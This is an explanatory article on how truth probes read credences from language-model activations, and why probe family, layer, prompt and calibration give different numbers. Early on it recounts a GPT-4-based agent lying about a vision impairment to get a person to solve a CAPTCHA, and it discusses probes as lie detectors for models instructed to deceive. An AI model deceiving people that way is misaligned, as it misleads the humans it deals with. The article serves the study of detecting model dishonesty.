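# Why different probes, layers and prompts read different credences from one language model

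## What does it mean to read a credence from a model's activations?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. The intermediate numbers in this computation are called activations. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the activations alone. Such a probe usually returns a number between 0 and 1, which researchers often treat as the model's credence in the statement. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) defines credence as subjective probability, or degree of belief. For example, a person with a credence of 0.25 that it will rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four.

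One model yields many such numbers for one statement, because changing the probe, the layer or the wording around the statement can change the result. It is not obvious which of these numbers, if any, should be called a credence.

### Why researchers want one number

Language models sometimes output falsehoods because they lack the relevant knowledge, and sometimes apparently despite having it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, cite a case from OpenAI in which an agent built on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have a vision impairment. The lie was easy to spot because the agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot. Probes are meant for cases without such a remark. A low credence in a statement the model asserts suggests dishonesty, while a high credence in a falsehood it asserts suggests an honest error.

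Some evidence suggests that probes can help here. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applied an established truth probe to Google's Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to deceive. The probe still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, meaning a random true statement scored above a random false one 98% of the time. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. To call a particular assertion a lie, an investigator also needs a number for that assertion and a threshold to compare it with.

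Other uses need the number itself. Chalmers proposes a "thought log", a running record of an AI system's attitudes. His example entry for a chess program is a judgement, with credence 0.8, that a certain move will win. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use probe probabilities to measure how stable a belief is. They pair each statement that a model believes with each of the other statements that the model does not reject, and count how often the believed statement's probability stays above a threshold.

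Another way to get a credence is to ask the model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard method: show the model six worked examples, present the statement with the options A (correct) and B (incorrect), and divide the probability of A by the combined probability of A and B. If A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.2, the result is 0.75. This is a weak check on honesty, because it relies on the model's outputs, which the investigator distrusts. Dies and colleagues add that such answers may not be calibrated and can shift with the wording of the question. Probes don't fully avoid the wording problem, because the activations they read also depend on a prompt.

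### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. "The city of Paris is in France." has eight tokens if each word and the full stop count as one. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens' vectors into each token's vector, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron then transforms each vector separately.

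Both parts add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Here, an activation means the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position. Other names for it include "hidden state" and "activation vector" (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026).

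*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. The Paris sentence has eight tokens, so it produces 256 activations across the 32 layers, or about a million numbers, none of them labelled. In these models, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The activations at "Paris" therefore contain no information about the country, which is named later, and only those at the end of the sentence can contain information about the whole statement.

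### From an activation to a probability

A linear probe consists of a direction w, which is a list of as many weights as the activation h has entries, and a single constant b. It computes a score,

s = w·h + b,

by multiplying each entry of h by its weight, adding up the products and adding b. Geometrically, the score measures how far the activation lies along the direction w, and b fixes where zero falls. The score can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function,

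σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12.

To find w, Poulis and colleagues start from 1,594 sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, and set 478 aside for testing. They run the others through the model and record the activation over the final full stop at a given layer. They then subtract the average over the training sentences from each activation, which has the same effect as setting b to minus the product of w and that average. An optimiser adjusts w over 1,000 steps to reduce a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. For a true sentence, the penalty is 0.11 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1.

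Once the experimenter has w, they run the model once on the Paris sentence and take the activation at the full stop. They subtract the average, multiply by w to get a score, and apply the sigmoid. A score of 3, for example, gives a readout of about 0.95.

The training labels record where cities are, not what the model believes, so on its face 0.95 is an estimate of how likely the sentence is to be true, given this activation. Calling it the model's credence requires a further assumption. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) explicitly assumes that its probes approximately recover "degrees of belief latently assigned to statements by a language model". "Latently" implies that the credence is supposed to be in the model before anyone builds a probe, so that the probe measures it as a thermometer measures a room's temperature.

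The success of probes lends this some support. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares probing to decoding brain scans, where researchers train a classifier to infer what a person's brain represents from its pattern of activity. It also describes a truth classifier that used layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and reached 94% accuracy on a test set of unambiguous statements. That accuracy shows that a simple rule can extract information about truth from the activations. It doesn't show whether the model's credence in the Paris sentence is 0.95 or 0.7, since both count as a correct answer.

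Another reason to doubt the exact figure is that it depends on the scale of w and b. Doubling both leaves every verdict and the order of all statements unchanged, but it raises a score of 2 to 4 and the corresponding probability from 0.88 to 0.98. Schouten and colleagues note that the length of w alone controls how confident their linear probes are. If some direction separates all the training sentences, a longer w always lowers the penalty, and training stops only because the experimenter limits the number of steps or discourages large weights. The difference between 0.95 and 0.99 may then reflect those settings.

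Some of the people closest to probing are cautious about reading credences this way. Chalmers accepts that probing applies to belief-like attitudes but thinks it does not obviously extend to probabilities. Dies and colleagues correct their probe outputs against labelled data but still decline to equate them with a uniquely defined credence inside the model.

### What the experimenter has to choose

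A readout is the whole procedure that ends in a probability. Six choices go into it, and published work differs on all of them.

- Training statements. Poulis and colleagues fit each probe to one type of statement, such as the city sentences. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which uses truth probes as a second way of measuring what a model believes, mixes four datasets with 400 statements from each. Dies and colleagues add statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk, on which a model ought to suspend judgement. Their probe therefore returns three probabilities, for true, false and neither.

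- Prompt template, the fixed wording around the statement. Poulis and colleagues compare the bare sentence with versions that put a question in front of it ("Is the following correct?") and "Answer:" after it. Dies and colleagues present each statement as a user's message in a chat, whereas *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* leaves out the chat formatting.

- Layer. Poulis and colleagues fit a probe at every layer. Dies and colleagues keep the one layer whose probabilities best fit a separate set of labelled statements. Convenience can enter as well: *Decodability is Not Causality* used layer 20 of its model, although accuracy had peaked at layer 21, because of the constraints of another tool.

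- Token position. Marks and Tegmark use the punctuation mark at the end of the sentence. A template that ends in "Answer:" moves the final position to a colon, so this choice is not independent of the wording. Schouten and colleagues use the word "correct" or "incorrect" in their prompts, and the main probe of Dies and colleagues trains on activations from many tokens of the statement.

- Probe family, the recipe for finding w. Marks and Tegmark compare three: logistic regression, which is the procedure described above; mass-mean probing, which takes the direction from the average false statement to the average true one; and contrast-consistent search (CCS), which works from pairs of opposite statements without truth labels. Recipes can disagree about the direction even when each of them works. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) probed a different property, which of two conflicting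 instructions prevails, and its three recipes reached peak accuracies of 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97. The average cosine similarity between their directions ran from 0.02 to 0.30, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.

- Mapping from score to probability. The sigmoid alone is the simplest. Dies and colleagues hold that raw scores cannot be read as probabilities and fit a second model to convert them. Schouten and colleagues put each statement to the probe in an affirmed and a denied version and combine the results as ½(1 + p⁺ − p⁻), so that 0.9 for the affirmed version and 0.2 for the denied one give 0.85.

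Four templates, 32 layers and three probe families give 384 readouts of the Paris sentence, even with the training statements, token position and mapping held fixed.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Some differences between readouts matter more than others. Suppose one readout gives 0.95 to the statement that Paris is in France and 0.80 to the statement that Surat is in India, both of which are true. The table compares these values with invented results from other readouts.

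| Readout | Paris is in France | Surat is in India |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Different probabilities, same ranking | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Different ranking | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Opposite verdicts | 0.72 | 0.35 |

In the mildest case, two readouts give different probabilities but the same ranking. Halving w and b, for example, turns 0.95 and 0.80 into 0.81 and 0.67. Both readouts put Paris ahead of Surat and have the same AUROC on any test set, so a researcher who reports only AUROC will miss the difference, which matters to anyone who wants to know how confident the model is. Dies and colleagues found a similar pattern in their stability measure. Two ways of estimating it gave positively correlated rankings of beliefs in every setting but substantially different values, and they advise against comparing values across estimators or probes.

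Two readouts that rank statements differently disagree about more than scale. If one assigns two statements 0.95 and 0.80 and the other assigns them 0.80 and 0.95, no order-preserving rescaling can turn one pair into the other, so the readouts must be using different directions or different activations. Both still classify the two statements as true, but a fact-checker who starts with the model's least certain claim would check a different statement first depending on the readout.

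Opposite verdicts occur when two readouts put the same statement on different sides of 0.5. In the table, Surat falls from 0.80 to 0.35 while Paris stays above 0.5. This is the worst case for a lie detector, because if the model asserts that Surat is in India, one readout classes the assertion as sincere and the other classes it as a lie. Lowering b by 2 and leaving w alone is enough to produce exactly these figures, and it does not change the ranking. Two readouts can therefore disagree about verdicts without disagreeing about direction, although they can also disagree about both.

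### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Underdetermination means that the evidence does not settle which answer is correct, though one may be. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, I know only that you spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2, so I can't tell whether you bought one orange or two. Indeterminacy means that no further fact makes one of the answers correct. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine held that translation is indeterminate because nothing objective decides which rendering of a sentence is right. If the model has a definite credence about Surat, at least one of 0.80 and 0.35 is wrong, and a better experiment might show which, but no experiment could do so if the model has no definite credence.

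## Why do different probe families give the same activation different probabilities?

Probe families can give the same activation different probabilities because each is trained to solve a different problem. Mass-mean probing compares the average activations of true and false statements, logistic regression fits truth labels, and CCS searches for a direction along which a statement and its denial get opposite answers. All three then use a sigmoid to turn their scores into probabilities, whether or not the scores are on a suitable scale.

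In an invented example, each activation has two numbers instead of 4,096. True statements have an average activation of (1, 1), false ones average (−1, −1), and the two are equally common. Within each class, the two numbers vary independently, the first with a variance of 1 and the second with a variance of 4. One statement has the activation (0.5, −1). Its first number is more typical of a true statement and its second of a false one, so whether a probe classifies the statement as true depends on how much weight it gives each number.

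### Mass-mean probing

A mass-mean probe takes its direction from the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and that of the false ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, p = σ(θ·h).

In the example, θ is (2, 2). The score is 2 × 0.5 + 2 × (−1) = −1, which the sigmoid turns into 0.27.

This calculation ignores how much activations vary within each class. The second number has a standard deviation of 2, so a value of −1 is only one standard deviation below the average true statement and is weak evidence of falsehood. Marks and Tegmark therefore also define a corrected version,

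p = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹h),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each entry varies within a class and how the entries vary together. In the example, the correction divides the first weight by 1 and the second by 4, which leaves (2, 0.5). The score becomes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the probability 0.62. The verdict has flipped from false to true, although the activation and the training statements are the same.

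Statisticians call the corrected version linear discriminant analysis. If each class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, 0.62 is exactly the share of true statements among those with this activation, which is a good reason to prefer the corrected version in this example. But Σ describes the variation in one dataset and may be wrong for another. Marks and Tegmark use the corrected version on test statements from the training dataset and the plain version on statements from other datasets. Under that rule, the activation (0.5, −1) gets 0.62 if it comes from the training dataset and 0.27 otherwise.

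Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and when there are fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated Σ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, make it invertible by adding a constant λ to each diagonal entry. When λ is very large, the result points in the plain mass-mean direction, and as λ shrinks, the covariance matters more. In the two-number example, the score changes sign at λ = 2, so the classification depends on the experimenter's choice of λ.

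Sadeghi and Becker tested this family of directions on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 when λ was near the average within-class variance, but 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain mean difference. The correction does not always matter this much. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) found that a plain mean-difference probe matched logistic regression on medical exam questions (*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*).

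The scale of a plain mass-mean score depends on the distance between the two class averages, measured in the units of the model's activations. If every activation in the example were ten times larger, both θ and h would grow tenfold, so the plain score would go from −1 to −100 and the probability from 0.27 to almost zero. The corrected score would stay at 0.5, because Σ would grow a hundredfold and cancel the change.

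Sadeghi and Becker report an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and of 4,000 to 7,000 in Google's Gemma-3-12B. If a change of units produced that gap, it would multiply plain mass-mean scores by at least 400,000. A plain mass-mean probability close to 0 or 1 may therefore reflect the size of a model's activations more than any confidence in the statement.

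The offset is also a matter of convention. Marks and Tegmark subtract the average of the whole dataset from each activation and use no constant b. Mishra and colleagues put the boundary halfway between the two class averages. These methods agree only if half the training statements are true. If 80% of the statements in the example were true, the dataset average would be (0.6, 0.6) instead of (0, 0), the plain score would fall from −1 to −3.4, and the probability would drop to 0.03. A larger share of true statements therefore lowers the probability given to a statement, when it should raise it.

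### Logistic regression

Logistic regression chooses direction, scale and offset together. For training statements with scores sᵢ = w·hᵢ + b and labels yᵢ (1 for true, 0 for false), it minimises

L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log σ(sᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(sᵢ))] + (α/2)‖w‖².

The first part is the average of the logarithmic penalty that Poulis and colleagues use. The second part, called regularisation or an L2 penalty, grows with the squared length of w, and the experimenter sets its strength α.

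When true and false statements overlap, the labels alone determine the scale. Suppose ten training statements share one activation and seven of them are true. The first part of the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.7, because a higher probability would raise the loss on the three false statements more than it would lower the loss on the seven true ones. Marks and Tegmark prove that for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and unlimited data, logistic regression finds the same direction as the corrected mass-mean probe. In the two-number example, logistic regression would also find the same scale, and so return 0.62.

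Training sets for probes are often too small for the classes to overlap. For example, Poulis and colleagues train on 1,116 city sentences with 4,096 numbers in each activation. In that many dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 1,116 points into two groups, even if the labels are random. Once w separates the classes, making it longer always improves the fit, so without an L2 penalty there is no best w.

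In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied what happens if training continues anyway using gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. They proved that the length of w grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps t, while its direction approaches that of the maximum-margin boundary, the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest training statements.

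For those nearest statements, the theorem gives a score of about log t, plus a remainder that is usually bounded. Ignoring the remainder, a new statement half as far from the boundary gets a probability of 0.91 after 100 steps, 0.97 after 1,000 and 0.999 after a million, though the model and the statement stay the same. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that in the separable case "the meaningful object is the asymptotic direction". The direction of w is enough to sort statements into true and false, but a credence also depends on the length of w.

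The maximum-margin direction can differ from both mass-mean directions, since it depends only on the training statements closest to the boundary. Marks and Tegmark give an example. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not at right angles. If the unrelated feature varies among the training statements, logistic regression tilts its boundary to reduce interference from that feature. The tilt can improve classification, but w no longer points along the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark prefer the plain mean difference for finding the truth direction, partly because adding it to activations tends to change the model's answers more. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive optimisers such as Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, can also lead to a different direction.

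A penalty gives w a finite length, but that length depends on α. For a probe with no offset, trained on one true statement at +1 and one false statement at −1 on a line, the loss is lowest where αw = σ(−w). With α = 0.27, w is 1 and the probe gives the true statement a probability of 0.73. With α = 0.06 the probability is 0.88, and with α = 0.0045 it is 0.98. All three probes classify both statements correctly and rank all statements in the same order.

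In the two-number example, a penalty that halved the corrected weights from (2, 0.5) to (1, 0.25) would lower the score to 0.25 and the probability from 0.62 to 0.56. A real penalty usually also changes the weights' direction, because shrinking some weights raises the training loss less than shrinking others.

Researchers rarely choose α with the meaning of the probabilities in mind. Schouten and colleagues keep a standard software library's default. Mishra and colleagues set the library's parameter C, which is inversely related to α, to 1.0. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses a related kind of linear regression, tries a broad range of penalties and keeps the one that performs best on validation data. If performance means accuracy or AUROC, this selects for good sorting and ranking and does not directly test the scale. The same α also has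 different effects in different models. A model with larger activations needs smaller weights to produce the same scores, so the penalty restrains them less unless the experimenter first rescales the activations.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents CCS, a method for training probes without truth labels. CCS turns each yes–no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into a contrast pair of two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". Exactly one of the two is true.

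The activations of the two texts also differ simply because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To keep the probe from picking up on this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". A linear probe and a sigmoid then give each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

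consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = (min{p⁺, p⁻})².

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for every input, and the confidence loss is there to prevent that. After training, Burns and colleagues average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to get one readout, ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻), as Schouten and colleagues also do. The table shows the losses and the readout for several pairs of probabilities.

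| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Readout for "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.5 |

Among pairs of probabilities that add up to 1, the CCS loss always falls as the probabilities move away from 0.5. If the model has a credence of 0.7 in an answer, a probe that reports 0.7 has a loss of 0.09 on that pair, while a probe that reports 0.99 has almost none. In logistic regression, false statements in the training data can pull an overconfident probability back down. CCS has no labels, so it lacks this correction. If the two texts in each pair fall on opposite sides of the boundary, lengthening the weight vector eventually drives the loss towards zero, as it does in logistic regression on separable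 classes.

The pairs (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) have the same loss but opposite readouts. Reversing the signs of the weights and the offset turns one into the other, so CCS can find a direction without determining which end is "true". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues try both assignments and keep the one with the higher test-set accuracy, which requires labels. They also describe a method that uses statements joined by "and" instead of labels. The direction itself is also uncertain, because Schouten and colleagues cite a proof that for any CCS probe there is another, arbitrary probe with the same loss.

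Averaging can also hide incoherent probabilities. In the last pair in the table, "Yes" and "No" both get 0.9, but the readout is 0.5, the same as when both get 0.5.

*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) showed that a CCS probe's verdict depends only on which text in the pair gets the higher score. The probability also depends on the values of the two scores. Scores of 1 and −1 give a readout of 0.73. Scores of 6 and 4 have the same gap, but the sigmoid gives both texts a probability above 0.98, so the readout is 0.51. A CCS probe can therefore sort answers well while nearly all its probabilities are close to 0.5.

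Fry and colleagues tested CCS on UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with an encoder that reads the question and a decoder that produces the answer. On a set of yes–no questions, CCS gave much more confident probabilities from the encoder's activations than from the decoder's, but its accuracy was 52% on the encoder, barely better than guessing, and 98% on the decoder. Fry and colleagues recommend that researchers stop treating CCS outputs as probabilities. Burns and colleagues had already listed improving calibration as future work.

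Training also starts from random weights, so different runs can produce different probes. Burns and colleagues run CCS ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss. Schouten and colleagues propose a more stable variant that looks for a boundary across which the two activations in each pair are mirror images. Its loss involves only a direction of length one, so the scale must be set another way.

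### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Many of these differences are only in scale or offset, which labelled data can correct. The usual method is Platt scaling, which converts the probe's score s to the probability σ(a·s + c). The experimenter fits the scale a and the offset c so that these probabilities match the labels of statements the probe has not seen as well as possible. If a CCS probe has "true" and "false" the wrong way round, the fitted a is negative, which also corrects the sign.

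The table applies this to the two-number example, with Gaussian classes and unlimited labelled data.

| Probe | Weights | Score | Probability | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mass-mean | (2, 2) | −1 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Covariance-corrected | (2, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Corrected, weights halved | (1, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Platt scaling removes the effect of halving the weights. It also makes the plain mass-mean probe's probability less extreme, but that probe still classifies the statement as false. Both 0.40 and 0.62 are perfectly calibrated, because 40% of the statements that share this one's plain score of −1 are true, and 62% of those that share its corrected score of 0.5 are true.

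The two probes also rank statements differently. Every probe in the table gives 0.5 to an activation of (0, 0). The plain probe ranks the statement at (0.5, −1) below that point, and the corrected probe ranks it above. Platt scaling with a positive a preserves the order of each probe's scores, so it cannot make the two rankings agree without a change in a probe's direction.

Recalibration has had mixed success. Mishra and colleagues measured the expected calibration error of their medical probes, which is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual share of correct answers across ten bands of probability. An error below 0.05 usually counts as good. The raw error was 0.341, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.135. Isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.234. It can fit any curve that never decreases, but it needs more data than Platt scaling, and they had only about 100 labelled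 examples to fit it on. The final test also used only about 100 examples, or about ten per band. With so few, chance alone can produce gaps of around 0.1, so the probes may have been better calibrated after Platt scaling than 0.135 suggests.

Schouten and colleagues instead rescale their probes so that the probabilities for statements without preceding context have the same variance in every family. This stops a probe from appearing more sensitive to context just because its weight vector is longer. But the rescaling doesn't use labels to correct the probabilities, so all the families could still be equally overconfident.

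Even accurate labels describe the world, not what the model believes. Suppose a model is overconfident and has a credence of 0.99 in every statement in a group, but only 70% of them are true. If a probe gives all of them the same score, Platt scaling will move its output to 0.7. This makes the output more accurate about whether the statements are true but less accurate about the model's credence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, raise the same general concern about training labels: a map shows that Bissau is not in Congo, but not whether the model has learned anything about Bissau.

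### Probes with a third answer

All the probes so far divide the probability between true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that this leaves no category for statements about which a model has no information. If a two-way probe returns 0.5, the model may be uncertain, or the probe may be unable to tell the two classes apart. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested two-way probes on such statements, using sentences about invented places like "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The probes often labelled these true or false with high confidence.

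Their alternative, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), uses three linear probes. One separates true statements from everything else, another does the same for false statements, and the third does so for statements that are neither. Each probe reads all the tokens of a statement instead of only the last.

Training the "true" probe takes two steps. The first fits a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a wide-margin boundary, on whole statements. This step assumes that each true statement contains at least one token with a truth signal and that the other statements contain none. The second step picks out the highest-scoring tokens from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and trains another support vector machine to separate them from all other tokens. The "false" and "neither" probes are trained in the same way.

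To combine the three, they rescale and shift each probe's score to get a value z, and apply the softmax function:

p(true) = exp(z_true) / [exp(z_true) + exp(z_false) + exp(z_neither)].

The other two probabilities are calculated the same way, and all three add up to 1. If the scores are 1.0 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.8 for neither, the probabilities are 0.44, 0.20 and 0.36. Leaving out "neither" and dividing 0.44 by 0.44 + 0.20 gives 0.69. The 0.44 is the probability that the statement is true as opposed to false or neither, while 0.69 is the probability that it is true given that it is either true or false. A two-way probe also estimates this second probability, so only 0.69 is comparable with its output.

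This affects what a model is judged to believe. Dies and colleagues count a statement as believed if "true" is the most probable of the three answers, which can happen at any probability above one third. A probability of 0.44 could therefore count as belief in their system, but would count as disbelief if it came from a two-way probe. Their two methods of estimating belief stability, which gave substantially different values, also treat the third answer, "neither", differently. One includes it in the total, so it counts against a belief, and the other considers only cases with a definite truth value.

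A third answer also allows a statement to score low on both "true" and "false". This can't happen in a two-way probe, because both probabilities come from a single direction and sum to one. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the "true" and "false" directions of their separate probes were not exact opposites in the 16 models they studied.

The meaning of the "neither" probability depends on the training examples. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use invented names because a model is very unlikely to have learned anything about them, but they acknowledge that the approach needs further validation. A fact the model has only partly learned about a real city may not produce the same activations as an invented city, in which case the probability of "neither" is a poor measure of ordinary uncertainty. *Does It Know?* also extends CCS with a third class, but calls it "uncertain" and trains the probe on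 unlabelled data. Its probability of "true" is relative to a different set of alternatives from sAwMIL's, so identical values would not show that the two probes agree.

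## How much do equally accurate probes disagree?

Researchers can't use accuracy to choose between probes that are equally accurate but disagree about individual statements. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) call it predictive multiplicity when models that perform almost equally well make conflicting predictions about the same cases.

Their simplest example has 100 cases with two yes–no features, with 25 cases for each of the four combinations. The correct label is positive if a case has exactly one of the features and negative if it has both or neither. No linear classifier gets more than 75 cases right, but four different ones reach 75, each misclassifying a different combination. Any two of the four disagree about 50 cases, and the predicted label for every case depends on which classifier the experimenter picks.

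Real data can behave similarly. The COMPAS dataset records whether criminal defendants in the US went on to reoffend. Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one on this dataset but made the opposite prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model was chosen from those within 1% of the best model's accuracy.

Truth probes can disagree less because they are usually more accurate. If two classifiers assign opposite labels to a statement, one of them must be wrong, so they can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. Two probes with 94% accuracy can therefore disagree on at most 12% of the test statements. The typical figure is probably lower. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a result that independently trained models disagree about as often as each is wrong, which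 would be 6% here.

But this limit applies only to verdicts, not to probabilities, and only to statements like those in the test set. On unfamiliar kinds of statement, both the error rates and the disagreement may be much higher.

### The spread of a statement's probability

Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, extend the idea from verdicts to probabilities. For a single case, they collect the outputs of all the models whose average loss is low enough. Applied to truth probes, this suggests a simple measure of disagreement about a statement x:

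spread(x) = max p(x) − min p(x),

where the maximum and minimum are over all near-best probes, meaning those whose held-out performance is within a small stated margin of the best. If one near-best probe gives "Surat is in India" 0.80, another gives it 0.35 and the rest fall in between, the spread is 0.45. Hsu and Calmon use a more elaborate measure from information theory, but for the same purpose. They point out that counting verdicts can exaggerate disagreement, since 0.49 and 0.51 are almost the same probability but fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

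The spread is only informative if the measure of performance depends on the probabilities themselves. AUROC does not, so if a researcher used it alone to choose the near-best probes, changing a probe's offset could give Surat any probability between 0 and 1, and every statement would have a spread of almost 1. The researcher could avoid this by using the logarithmic loss, or by first recalibrating all the probes on the same labelled data.

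Probes that perform well on average can still differ greatly on single statements. In a test set of 1,000 statements, lowering a probe's probability for one true statement from 0.95 to 0.05 raises its average logarithmic loss by only about 0.003.

No study appears to have published how much equally accurate truth probes disagree on individual statements. Researchers usually report one accuracy or AUROC per probe. For example, *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compares four types of probe by accuracy, which doesn't show whether the four give the same statement similar probabilities.

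*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring how much equally accurate probes disagree. They relabel statements about fictional or invented things as true, retrain a probe on the new labels, and count the ordinary true statements that it no longer classifies as true. This compares the probes on individual statements, but it uses true-or-not classifications rather than probabilities. The probes are also trained on different labels, so they are not equally good solutions to the same problem. Other evidence is even less direct.

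### Sensitivity to an irrelevant attribute

Two probes can have the same AUROC even if one of them partly measures something else. Suppose T is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and N is 1 for statements that contain the word "not" and 0 for the rest. The first probe's score is T and the second's is T + 0.5N. The second probe gives false statements 0 or 0.5 and true ones 1 or 1.5, so both probes rank every true statement above every false one and have an AUROC of 1. But only the second probe's score changes when N changes and T does not.

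This argument comes from *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026), which calls N a nuisance and measures its influence on real probes. Klein used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, and four pairs of target and nuisance. One target was whether a restaurant review praised the service, with the reviewer's opinion of the food as the nuisance. Another was whether a biography described a surgeon or a nurse, with gender as the nuisance. In the last two pairs, the target was whether a product review was negative. The nuisance was the presence of words like "not" in one and first-person words like "I" in the other.

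Klein averaged the activations over each text's tokens and fitted ten probes at each of seven depths. One was a mean-difference probe, five were logistic regressions with different penalties, and four used partial least squares, which finds a few directions along which the activations vary together with the label and predicts the label from those. This gave 70 probes for each model and pair, each trained on three different samples of 2,000 texts.

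In the main experiment, the nuisance was present in 90% of the training texts with the target and absent from 90% of those without it. To measure how much each probe relied on the nuisance, Klein used edited versions of the test texts that changed only the nuisance, for example by swapping the pronouns and first name in a surgeon's biography. Two other language models checked the edits. A probe's sensitivity is the average change in its score after such an edit, divided by the gap between its average scores for the two target classes. A sensitivity of 0 means that the edits cause no net change, and 1 means that they shift the score as much as a change of class would.

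The table shows the range of sensitivities among probes that were statistically equivalent to the best one, meaning that a 90% confidence interval for the difference in AUROC lay within ±0.01. The number of equivalent probes is in brackets.

| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 0.54–0.83 (9) | 0.25–0.63 (8) |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 (65) | 0.11–0.33 (61) |
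| Negative product review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 (45) | 0.02–0.11 (60) |
| Negative product review | First person | 0.11–0.22 (27) | 0.06–0.25 (49) |

The best occupation probe for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.998, and 64 others were equivalent to it. Yet changing a person's gender moved the score by 9% of the gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores in the least sensitive of these probes and by 42% in the most sensitive. Small differences in AUROC did not reliably predict this sensitivity. Among the more accurate probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, depending on the model and the pair.

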